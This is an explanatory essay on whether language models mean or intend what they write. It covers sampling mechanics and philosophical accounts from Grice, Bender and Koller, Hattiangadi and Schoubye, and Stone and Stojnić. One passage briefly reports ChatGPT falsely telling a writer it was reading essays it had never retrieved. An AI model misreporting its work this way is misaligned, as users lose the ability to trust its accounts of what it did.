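# Whether Language Models Mean or Intend Anything When They Sample Words

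## How a language model produces a sentence, and what meaning and intent require

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, picks one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the words, and repeats the process. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on models of this kind. People ask them about train times, symptoms and school essays, and read the replies as they would read any other English.

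People usually describe a human speaker as having something to say and finding words for it. A language model's procedure has no step that obviously corresponds to having something to say, and philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about what follows from this. Some hold that the output only looks like language. Others hold that it is ordinary English, which can be true or false regardless of what produced it. Still others think that the models mean what they write in much the same way people do. Part of the disagreement is about how the models work, but more of it is about the several senses of the word "meaning".

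### From scores to words

Language models work on tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and the divisions need not follow grammar. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

At every step, the network takes in all the tokens so far and computes a score, also called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) lay out the arithmetic in *The Token Not Taken*. The network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, h, which carries information from the whole context. Each token i in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, wᵢ, fixed by training. The score, zᵢ, measures how well the two lists line up, plus a small constant bᵢ for each token: zᵢ = wᵢ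 · h + bᵢ. Because h changes with the context, "late" can score high after "The train is" and low after "The capital of Spain is".

Scores can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary makes the values add up to one. A low temperature T concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high T spreads it out. Engineers mostly set the temperature by hand, although *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) also describes methods that predict it for each example or each step.

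In a simplified example, the text so far is "The train is" and only three tokens can come next, "late", "delayed" and "on" (as in "on time"), with scores of 0.665, 0.154 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 1.944, 1.166 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, about 4.11, gives probabilities of 0.473, 0.284 and 0.243. A temperature of 0.5 doubles each score before the exponential, which has the same effect as squaring the three probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one. A temperature of 2 halves each score, which has the same effect as taking the square roots of the probabilities and rescaling them.

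| Next token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 0.665 | 0.473 | 0.616 | 0.401 |
| delayed | 0.154 | 0.284 | 0.222 | 0.311 |
| on | 0 | 0.243 | 0.163 | 0.288 |

(Rounding makes the column for temperature 0.5 add up to slightly more than one.)

Nothing random has happened yet. The network outputs only a probability for each candidate token, and a separate piece of software, the decoder, draws one of them. One way to do this is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, "late" covers the stretch up to 0.473, "delayed" the stretch from there to 0.757, and "on" the rest. The decoder then generates a number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose stretch contains it. If the number is 0.61, the decoder appends "delayed", and the network computes a new distribution for what comes after "The train is delayed". If the number is 0.80,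 the result is "The train is on", which is not yet a claim about punctuality. Getting "time" requires another pass through the network and another draw, which could in principle produce "fire" instead.

A decoder can also take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In the example, this always gives "late". Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls towards zero. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software that offers that setting usually switches to greedy decoding or something close to it. Greedy text tends to become repetitive, which is one reason to sample. As a compromise, many decoders discard the least likely tokens, rescale the probabilities of the rest and draw from those.

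The network never ranks whole sentences in this loop. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of twenty tokens, and the system produces one of them token by token. They also object to calling the model itself random. The same network can be used with a greedy decoder or a sampling one, and even sampled text will be identical on a second run if the random-number generator starts from the same state and the rest of the computation is unchanged. A chatbot's sentence therefore depends on both the network, which assigns probabilities, and the decoder, which selects each token. Anyone who asks what the model "said" about the train has to decide whether to look at the distribution, which gives some weight to both answers, or at the sentence that was produced.

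Two of the three continuations in the example say nearly the same thing about the train, and the third says the opposite. The formula and the random draw apply to all three in the same way. If the random number had been 0.40 instead of 0.61, the passenger would have read "late" instead of "delayed" and learned nearly the same thing. At 0.80, the passenger would have read the opposite claim and might have stayed on the platform. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the combined share of "late" and "delayed" from 0.757 to 0.837, and the same operation widens the gap between those two near-synonyms. The three probabilities alone cannot show whether the network first divides probability between two claims about the train and then divides one claim's share between two wordings.

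Training determines the scores. In the first and longest phase, engineers show the network enormous quantities of text and adjust its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. A network with only this training writes fluently, but as Millière and Buckner point out, it has no built-in preference for truthful or useful text. Post-training adds one. In the version they describe, people rank several sampled responses to the same prompt, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings as a numerical score. A further round of training then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of response become more probable. If raters prefer a reply stating that the model has no live timetable to a reply with a guessed time, the tokens that open the first kind of reply become more probable. After post-training, the probabilities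 reflect what raters liked as well as what people have written, but the loop of scoring, drawing and appending stays the same. "Reasoning" models use the same loop to write a long stretch of intermediate text before the reply, since that text is also a sequence of tokens.

### Propositions, sentences and speakers

King (2024), in *Structured Propositions*, starts from the truism that two speakers can say the same thing with different sentences, as when a German says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker says "Snow is white." A proposition is the thing they have both said, and it is what is true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) adds that propositions also serve as the objects of belief, the referents of "that"-clauses, and the meanings of sentences, but it expresses doubt that a single kind of thing can fill all these roles. For the question about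 language models, truth and shareability matter most. "The train is late" and "The train is delayed" express the same proposition, or nearly the same one, since "delayed" may hint that something caused the lateness. "The train is on time" expresses a proposition that cannot be true together with them.

Sentence meaning is what the words mean by the conventions of the language, in their context. Speaker meaning is what a person means by uttering them on a particular occasion. The two are often the same, but everyday politeness depends on differences between them. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, someone at dinner asks, "Can you pass the salt?" The sentence is a question about the listener's ability, but the speaker means it as a request.

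A speaker can also accidentally say something other than what he means. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) describes a doctor who wants a nurse to give Mary, the patient in Room 9, her medication at six o'clock. His watch reads four, so he points at Room 9 and tells the nurse that "she" should have her medication in two hours. But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. According to his words and pointing, Jane should get the medication at seven, but he meant Mary, at six. If the nurse treats Jane, she has followed the instructions as the doctor gave them, but he can still rightly protest that he meant something else.

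### Grice's communicative intention

Accounts of speaker meaning usually start with the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Meaning* (1957), Grice first sets aside a use of the verb "mean" that has nothing to do with speakers. If a patient's spots mean measles, the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, but there may still be seats, because the conductor can make a mistake. Grice wants to explain the kind of meaning that the bell has and the spots lack.

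Grice uses counterexamples to work out what it takes to mean something by an act. Intending to produce a belief in somebody is not enough. A man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder, so that the detective will suspect B, has that intention, but he has not told the detective anything. To do so, he would also have to intend the detective to recognise his intention. Herod meets this condition too when he presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, because he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants her to believe it. Grice still does not count this as a case of meaning.

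A comparison shows what is missing. If you show a man a photograph of his wife behaving too familiarly with Mr Y, he will draw his conclusions whether or not he thinks you are informing him, just as he would if he had found the photograph lying about. If you draw him a picture of the same scene, its effect depends on whether he thinks you are telling him something or merely doodling. His recognition of your intention contributes to the effect only in the case of the drawing.

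The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) has an everyday case in which all the conditions hold. A motorist has stopped at an intersection at night with his lights off, and the driver of an oncoming car flashes hers. She intends:

1. that he believe that his lights are off;
2. that he recognise that she intends him to believe this;
3. that his recognising it be part of his reason for believing it.

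Later philosophers called an intention with this structure a communicative intention. Such an intention need not aim to produce a belief. A policeman who waves at a car to stop it has a communicative intention, but one who stops it by standing in the road does not. Grice adds that the audience must have some control over the effect, so that recognising the intention gives them a reason to respond and does not merely cause a reaction. If a certain grunt made a man blush whenever he recognised it as an attempt to make him blush, Grice would not say that the grunt meant anything.

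Under Grice's analysis, a driver who flashes the headlights must have the relevant intention but need not consciously rehearse the three clauses. Grice disclaims any wish to fill conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". Explicit plans are comparatively rare, Grice writes, and without one people presume that a speaker intends what the words normally convey. A machine's failure to rehearse the clauses is therefore a poor argument against its meaning anything.

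Critics have asked whether the clauses are too strict even for people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a station employee who reads a list of departures over the loudspeaker and does not care whether passengers believe it. She lacks the intention in the first clause, but it would be odd to conclude that she means nothing by "The next London train departs at 4 pm". If she is a counterexample, a system's lack of intention to affect a reader does not by itself show that it means nothing. However, she understands what she is reading out, which may be why people are willing to say that she means it.

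In 1957 Grice suggested, tentatively, that what a sentence means in general consists in what people intend to bring about by uttering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a mistake to treat this as his settled view, as many readers do, because his 1968 paper explains sentence meaning through patterns in what speakers mean but describes those patterns with semantic notions that no facts about intentions can replace. On either reading, a sentence has its general meaning because of a whole community of speakers, so it could keep that meaning on an occasion when nobody in particular means anything by it. Grice himself noted that a traffic light turning red means that the traffic is to stop, yet it would be very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the city authority, meant this by that particular change of light. He still thought that somebody's intentions must be involved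 somehow, but he took the matter no further.

### Three questions that run together

When people ask whether a chatbot "really means" what it writes, they may be asking whether the text expresses a proposition, whether the system means that proposition in something like Grice's sense, or whether it chose the wording from among different ways of saying the same thing.

The answers can vary independently. When an automatic display at a station reads "The 9.15 is delayed", the text expresses a proposition that passengers can check against the clock. Nobody thinks the display has intentions, and an engineer wrote the wording into a template long ago. The employee at the loudspeaker may well mean what she announces, although someone else chose the words. The doctor with the stopped watch chose his words and meant something by them, but they expressed a different proposition. Stone and Stojnić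 limit their argument to the text. They consider it a further and harder question whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain when it outputs that sentence.

The question about wording is more awkward to ask about a language model than about the doctor. Someone choosing between "late" and "delayed" has ordinarily already settled that the train is not on time and is looking for a way to say so. In the worked example, a single draw settles both what the sentence claims and how it is worded. Some philosophers would not call the draw a choice in any case. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that randomness adds variety to the output without adding an author.

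Pointing out that a language model multiplies lists of numbers and picks words at random does not settle any of the three questions. Millière and Buckner use the term Redescription Fallacy for arguments that deny a system a capacity merely because its workings can be described in low-level terms. A piano can be described as hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony, and a brain can be described as a mass of firing neurons. A critic has to show that a system that fits the low-level description could not have the capacity in question. Rejecting this quick argument against meaning and intent in language models does not provide an argument in favour of them.

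### The three-claim puzzle

Stone and Stojnić put the difficulty as three claims, each of which has something going for it and which cannot all be true:

1. The text that chatbots produce is meaningful.
2. For that text to be meaningful, chatbots must have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots do not have communicative intentions.

Once someone complains about a language model's text, it seems hard to deny that the text is meaningful. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her select essays for a literary agent, and it told her it was reading every word of essays it had never retrieved. Calling that reply false, as everyone does, treats it as expressing a proposition. Complaining that chatbots make up quotations does the same.

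Grice's work supports the demand for communicative intentions, as does the work of later philosophers who held that intentions help determine which words a speaker has used. English has two words spelled "racket", one for a piece of sporting equipment and one for a loud noise. On a view that David Kaplan defended, the speaker's intention determines which of the two the speaker has produced. Many philosophers also think the speaker's intention fixes what "that" and "there" refer to. If so, when there is no intention behind a text, it is unclear which words the text contains, and this problem arises before the question of whether the text is true.

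Stone and Stojnić question whether chatbots have such intentions because of how post-training works. A reward model scores pieces of text in their contexts, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently favour texts that convey one particular proposition over texts that convey another. It might simply favour certain words. Its scores also follow the raters' pooled preferences rather than the current reader's state of mind. Grice's third clause requires the reader's recognition of the intention to help produce the effect, and it is hard to see what in such a score could correspond to that. The argument is weighty but not a proof, because it concerns what training rewards, and a trained network may contain more than anyone set out to reward.

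The main positions differ over which of the claims to reject or qualify. Emily Bender and her colleagues, as Stone and Stojnić read them, deny that the text is meaningful and say that readers supply the meaning. Stone and Stojnić deny that whatever produces meaningful text must have a communicative intention. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that chatbots lack such intentions. Another group keeps the link between meaning and intention but allows the intentions to belong to the people who wrote the training text, the engineers who built the system, or a character the system plays.

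## The view that sampled text has neither meaning nor intent

In 1982 the literary scholars Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels published *Against Theory* in the journal Critical Inquiry. In its best-known example, a walker on a beach finds a stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand and assumes that somebody wrote it there. Then a wave washes up, recedes, and leaves the second stanza underneath. She can now attribute the marks to an unusual author, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or to erosion. Knapp and Michaels argue that if she settles on erosion, she must conclude that the marks only look like words.

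According to *Intention, Interpretation, and the Balance of Theory*, the thesis behind the example is that an author's intention and a text's meaning are the same thing, so literary theory has no relation between them to describe. Michaels has defended this thesis ever since, and according to *What if?*, a response to one of his later essays, he keeps returning to the poem on the sand. If he is right, the output of a language model without intentions has no more meaning than the marks left by the wave. *Against Theory, now with bots!* applies the argument to machines, starting from the question of whether Siri's answers deserve legal protection as speech.

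However, the wave has neither an intention to write verse nor a history that connects it with English speakers. Its second stanza is a coincidence, and nobody would expect a third. A language model produces English consistently because engineers trained it on text that English speakers wrote. Someone who agrees that the wave wrote no words may therefore be responding to the missing history rather than the missing intention. Stone and Stojnić also deny that waves write words, and they give the missing history as the reason. The sceptic needs an argument that intention matters even when the history is present.

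### Octopus and parrot

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone, though they accept that the text it trains on is meaningful. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey. Those intents usually concern things outside language, such as trains or bears. A system that receives only form (the marks or sounds themselves) has the expressions but, they argue, no way to work out the intents.

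They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through a telegraph cable on the seabed. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is extremely good at spotting patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It handles small talk well. Then the islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for advice. The octopus knows which messages tended to follow which, but it has no idea what a coconut is. When a bear attacks her and she asks for help, the octopus has nothing useful to send and, in the words of *Denotation Without Answerability*, an online essay on language models and reference, "the conversation fails fatally".

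The octopus example is easy to attack as a forecast of how badly such a system would perform, but Bender and Koller's claim about meaning does not depend on that forecast. A language model has processed far more than two people's chatter, including many texts about catapults and bears. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply to Bender and Koller that a model can pick up the inferential relations between concepts. As the essay interprets this reply, a model could at least recommend a smaller coconut, or ask what colour the bear is before advising the islander whether to climb a tree. But Bender and Koller are asking what connects the word "bear" in the octopus's message with bears, and a correct answer about climbing trees does not supply that connection.

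Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). A stochastic parrot strings pieces of language together according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to what they mean. According to the paper, the output sounds like somebody talking because people understand one another by picturing who is speaking and what the speaker takes for granted, and they do this automatically even when a machine produced the text. The meaning they seem to grasp in such text is then, in a phrase that Stone and Stojnić quote, "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language".

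This view resembles Knapp and Michaels's, but *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* points out that the two have different foundations. Knapp and Michaels think that meaning and intention are one thing, so neither can occur without the other, whereas Bender and her colleagues treat them as two things and hold that words need intention to ground them. That position requires an argument for why meaning cannot occur without intention, and Stone and Stojnić complain that the 2021 paper only alludes to the philosophical basis.

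### The bat in the window

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions and some beliefs about language. They conclude that because language models lack the right intentions and beliefs, their output has no literal meaning, even when it is a sentence as plain as "The train is late". This is a stronger claim than that the model doesn't mean anything by the sentence.

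Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two words spelled "bat", so the sentence can express a proposition about a flying mammal or one about sports equipment. She seems to express whichever one she has in mind. A critic might answer that the situation determines which one she expresses, since hearers can usually tell which kind of bat is around.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore change the case so that the situation and the intention conflict. Sita sees something in the window, takes it for an animal, and says her sentence. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sporting equipment and takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If the hearers' reasonable interpretation fixed the meaning, what she said would be true. In another variation, Sita knows that the thing is one kind of bat or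 the other but cannot tell which. It would be strange for her to say flatly that a bat is stuck in the window, although one reading of the sentence must be true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain that a sincere assertion requires her to intend one of the two.

The same problem affects sentences without any ambiguous word. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," most readers assume that Maya was wearing her own glasses. A reader who knows that Sita has poor eyesight may assume that Sita was wearing hers, and with enough background, either woman could be wearing the other's. Similarly, if Malik is a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true when he is compared with other five-year-olds and false when he is compared with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that without a speaker who intends one reading, there is no fact about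 which one the sentence expresses.

So far the argument shows at most that some of a model's sentences are indeterminate. To cover all of them, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that every word is in a similar position. Marks have meaning only through linguistic conventions, which differ between communities, so something has to settle which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain, and Sita's intention decides which English she is speaking. On this account, intention is necessary for meaning but not sufficient. Among Canadians in Toronto, Sita has no reason to expect anyone to think of a car, so she cannot use the sentence to talk about one.

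The step from "boot" to all words is easier to resist than the bat case. If a chatbot has been answering a Londoner in British spelling about a car that will not start, the conversation seems to settle which meaning of "boot" applies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that the rest of the conversation is also just marks until someone's attitudes connect it with a convention. But the Londoner has such attitudes, so the argument still needs a reason why they must belong to whoever produced the sentence.

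The attitudes that Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account requires are implicit, so speakers don't have to think about conventions. Children speak well without even having the concept of a convention. For example, Sita has two concepts that correspond to the two words "bat", and if a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak, she intends to talk about an animal. Requiring only implicit attitudes makes the account plausible for people, but it also makes it harder to show that a language model lacks them.

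### Why a model would lack even implicit intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with the network's input. The software that splits text into tokens does so according to how often sequences of characters occur, and it gives "bat" the same number whether the text is about caves or cricket. After that, the network processes only lists of numbers. Engineers have trained the same kind of network on images, brain scans and protein data, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye see nothing in the numbers from which a network could determine which kind of data it was processing.

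Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about "bat" applies only to the start of the computation. The token always enters the network as the same list of numbers, but the network then adjusts the list to the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models end up with different representations for different senses of a word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this and keep their conclusion. They argue that a set of number lists is open to infinitely many interpretations, so a network could separate the two uses of "bat" perfectly and still contain nothing that makes one of them about animals.

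They next consider training. A network learns to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens go together, and any implicit intention it has is to get the next token right. This describes the first phase of training better than post-training, though Stone and Stojnić's doubts about reward models partly address post-training.

Finally, they compare how a person and a model answer a question. Someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She understands the names, remembers that the F train from Roosevelt Avenue stops at West 4th Street, near the university, and says so because she believes it and wants to help. A model produces its answer through a series of draws, each of which may add only a single letter. Sita could say "take the F" or "get on the F", but either way she would be giving the same directions. The candidate tokens in a draw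 don't share a proposition in this way, and some have no meaning at all. Because each draw constrains the later ones, the model can answer the same question with a correct route one time and a wrong one the next, even when the context is the same.

However, the randomness cannot be what makes the text meaningless. With greedy decoding the model would give the same directions every time, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still call them meaningless. For them, the variation is at most evidence that the words don't express a settled belief about the subway. Keshet also denies that a random draw could be a choice, but that is a separate question.

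### Borrowing reference from other speakers

People often refer to things they know almost nothing about. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her maths teacher. The proof was Gödel's, so her claim is false, but it is still about Peano, even though her only belief about him is wrong. Externalists explain this by facts outside Lucy's head, in particular the history that links her use of the name to the man. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that the same could hold for a language model, since it is trained on words that have histories of meaningful use. If so, Bender and Koller were wrong to say that the octopus received only form.

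Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that Lucy refers to Peano but deny that the name's history is enough to explain why. They cite Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, who held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you don't meet this condition. Lucy meets it because reading the web page gave her a concept of Peano, and that concept explains her later uses of the name. If she then called her own aardvark Peano, she would need a second concept. They conclude that a model without concepts cannot defer to other speakers' use of a name.

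Deference also doesn't resolve ambiguity. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, she can still report, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." What she reports depends on the first speaker's intention. A model has no single speaker to defer to. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed that a name in a system's output refers to the dominant source of the information associated with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, on this view, if a famous boxer dominates the training text for "Muhammad", a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

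Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, gives a different argument against the appeal to history. He argues that explaining why one thing is so rather than another requires citing a difference between them. Only untreated syphilis can lead to paresis, though it usually doesn't. Still, if John had untreated syphilis and José did not, that explains why John and not José developed paresis. History can explain in the same way why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks and behaves the same but exists only on another planet, because only H₂O figures in the word's history. But history cannot explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because every sample of water that anyone ever named also contained oxygen, so both figure in the word's history.

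An externalist might add that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who do not call pure oxygen "water". Ostertag replies that chemists also use the word for what comes out of the tap, and that even in the laboratory they use it for slightly different substances in different experiments. Speakers would have to defer to only the right uses, and it is hard to see how they could do this without the beliefs and discriminating abilities that a purely historical account leaves out.

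Ostertag's conclusion is narrower than Hattiangadi and Schoubye's. He accepts that model output could refer if models had referential intentions, or if reference did not depend on deference, though he doubts that either condition holds. The oxygen problem shows that a word's history alone does not fix what it refers to, but it does not show that the other factor has to be the intentions of whoever uses the word on a particular occasion.

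Lisa Titus's *Does ChatGPT Have Semantic Understanding?* (2024) is about understanding rather than reference. Titus argues against looking for semantic understanding in a system built on statistics about how words occur. If she is right, that supports the claim that models lack beliefs about what words mean, but it leaves open whether their text has a meaning. A station display can inform passengers that the 9.15 is delayed without understanding anything. The sceptic has to add that the engineer who wrote the display's template had the relevant intentions and that nobody has them for a chatbot's sentence.

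Piantadosi and Hill's appeal to inferential relations seems to avoid reference. A word like "and" refers to nothing in the world, and on their approach its meaning lies in the inferences it allows, such as the step from "A and B" to "A". Hattiangadi and Schoubye are willing to suppose that models follow this pattern, but they point out that an AND-gate, an electronic circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on, follows it too, and the circuit may represent voltages or lamps. For "and" to express conjunction, the strings on either side of it must already express propositions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's strings do.

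### How meaningless text could be useful

Anyone who denies that chatbot text is meaningful has to explain why people learn things from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves get facts from ChatGPT, such as the average height of a five-year-old. Their explanation adapts an example from Hilary Putnam. An ant crawling over sand leaves a trail that, by chance, looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". A reader named Sita knows that an ant made the trail, but she cannot help reading it, and one of her two concepts of a bat comes to mind. In effect, she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning she finds in it "ersatz".

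Readers can learn from a chatbot's output by pretending that it means something. Suppose you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal with the ability to fly. You take "bat" to denote the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. If a person had given this answer, the same clues would lead you to what they intended. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, the chatbot intends nothing, and you are only choosing the reading from which you stand to learn most. They acknowledge that this leaves unexplained how readers gain knowledge from the output. If it asserts nothing, it is not testimony, so readers must be learning from it in some other way.

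The account also limits how we can describe a chatbot's errors. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say only that ChatGPT's claim to be reading Amanda Guinzburg's essays was false on its most natural interpretation. Stone and Stojnić find this kind of paraphrase cumbersome, and they worry that it could be applied to people too, until all meaning depends on the interpreter. Cappelen and Dever use the same principle, that interpreters should choose the interpretation from which they learn most, to argue that the output does have that meaning. The two sides can agree about how a sensible person interprets the answer about bats, but they disagree about whether she discovers its meaning or invents it.

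Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If its text had the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would plausibly learn the same parameters and produce the same output as a model trained on English. They conclude that the output responds to statistical patterns and not to meaning. The scenario requires people with wildly different things to say to write the same sentences just as often, which is a lot to assume. In actual English, the patterns depend partly on what the words mean, because people tend to write "the train is late" when trains are late.

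### Dr. X and the nurse

Stone and Stojnić test the claim that meaning requires intention against human speech. Their Dr. X, the doctor with the stopped watch who pointed at Jane's room with Mary in mind, also writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child and accidentally sends it to the nurse, who carries out a test on a patient. Here too the nurse can fairly protest that she followed instructions, and it would be bizarre to tell her that the meaning was only an illusion. Stone and Stojnić hold that she was wrong only about what Dr. X meant. They argue that if meaning required a close match with intention, his words would have had no meaning, and much other human speech might have none either.

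A defender of Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that they never asked for a close match. On their view, intentions are necessary, and conventions limit what those intentions can achieve. Dr. X intends to speak English, to give an order, and to refer to the patient in the room he is pointing at, who he thinks is Mary. Two of his intentions pick out different people, but he still has intentions. The defender can also say that the text message was always about a school test and that the nurse made an understandable mistake, since people are often blameless when they act on a misreading. Both mishaps involve words with intentions behind them, whereas a chatbot's sentence would have to have meaning without any.

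The case of Dr. X is still a problem for the argument from the bat. Sita's hearers interpret her in the only way they reasonably can, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye let her own thought override that interpretation. The nurse in the corridor also interprets Dr. X in the only way she reasonably can, but in his case the pointing and the words seem to override his thought. Stone and Stojnić can account for both judgments without appealing to intention. On their theory, the word Sita uttered depends on which item her mental vocabulary supplied, and linguistic rules determine whom "she" refers to. Sita's falsehood therefore shows that something about her fixed the word "bat", but not that it was an intention.

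### No single neuron has intentions

*Denotation Without Answerability* objects that Hattiangadi and Schoubye's story about tokens and numbers would be another case of the Redescription Fallacy, and would also rule out intentions in people. A description of neurons firing in a brain would mention no intentions either, yet people have them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a good answer, because their argument does not reason from the parts to the whole. Sita intends to talk about an animal if a thought about an animal explains what she says, which can be true however her neurons work. They deny that anything similar explains what a model writes. They think training gave the model associations between tokens but no memories of Jackson Heights that an answer could express.

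That answer commits them to a claim about what is inside a trained network, but they support it by describing the training. A network could get better at predicting sentences about the subway by learning to represent the subway. If researchers found an internal state that corresponded to the route and drove the wording of the directions, it would look much like an implicit intention as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define one. If they objected that the state is only a list of numbers, open to infinitely many interpretations, the objection about neurons would apply after all, because a pattern of firing neurons is open to just as many.

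## The view that sampled text has its ordinary meaning without any intent

Stone and Stojnić also think that meaning depends on what happens inside the system that produces a sentence, but they require something less demanding than an intention. They reject the second of the three claims in their puzzle, that chatbots must have communicative intentions for their text to be meaningful. In their view, text is meaningful if it consists of conventional forms, such as English words and constructions, whose causal history leads back through meaningful uses. The text also has to work as part of a discourse, for example by answering questions and withdrawing claims that are shown to be wrong, but nobody has to intend anything by it. They say that human speech gets its meaning in the same way, so machines don't need a separate theory.

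Text from older programs, such as a bank's form letter, means what the programs' designers set it up to mean. But a chatbot usually has no fixed data to put into words, and no engineer decided that ChatGPT should write "those pieces" to Amanda Guinzburg about her essays. Stone and Stojnić therefore look for what gives a chatbot's words their meaning in how the chatbot itself operates.

### Which "racket" it is

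Stone and Stojnić ask which words a sentence contains before asking what it means. Spelling and sound do not determine this, since people can misspell or mispronounce a word and still be using it, and "capital" and "Capitol" are different words that sound alike. Kaplan holds that the speaker's intention determines which word was used, but Stone and Stojnić argue that slips of the tongue refute this view. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" can say "tennis bat" instead. She has then used the word "bat" without intending to, so her intention did not determine which word she used.

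They propose instead that the word is whichever item her speech system selected from her mental lexicon, the store of words in her memory. Psychologists describe this selection as automatic and unconscious. Two speakers use the same word if the items they select go back to the same coining. One "racket" comes from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, by way of names of games in Latin and French. The other began in Middle English as an imitation of a noise.

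The slip also bears on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, from the bat in the window, that an ambiguous word like "bat" needs a speaker who intends one of its meanings. The tennis player was thinking of a racket, so she intended neither meaning, but she seems to have used the sporting word and not the one for the animal. They could answer that she still intended to speak English, but that is a weaker requirement than the one they drew from Sita's case.

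### How a network might select a word

Hearers have to work out which words they are hearing. Someone who knows only the sporting word and hears "cut the racket" must decide whether this is a strange order to take a racket apart or whether English has a second word "racket". Word boundaries can also be unclear, since "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it", said at a pool table. Stone and Stojnić think that a language model has a similar problem with tokens, which do not always match words. They think the important question is whether the network sorts its input into words, whatever form the input takes.

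They describe two features of networks that make this possible. The first is the embedding, a list of numbers that gives a word a position in a space with many dimensions. Training places words that occur in similar contexts near one another, and directions in the space can match distinctions of grammar or meaning. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, mentions the well-known example of Word2vec, a program that placed "king" in roughly the same direction and at the same distance from "queen" as "man" from "woman", although nobody had labelled any word as masculine or feminine. But Word2vec gives each spelling only one position, so both words spelled "racket" share it.

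The second feature, attention, removes this limit. At each layer, attention compares a token with others in the text, weights them by how well they match, and mixes information from them into the token's list of numbers. Different occurrences of the same spelling can therefore end up with different lists. Early in training, the lists for "racket" differ only by small random amounts. Training then pushes some of them towards values that help to predict "tennis", "serve" and "love", and others towards values that help to predict "din", "awful" and "banging". Stone and Stojnić compare the resulting patterns to entries in a mental lexicon. Each pattern exists because of earlier uses of one of the two words, which gives it the right kind of history. They conclude that models produce real words in the vast majority of cases, although a malfunction can produce the wrong word or no word at all, as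 a slip can in people.

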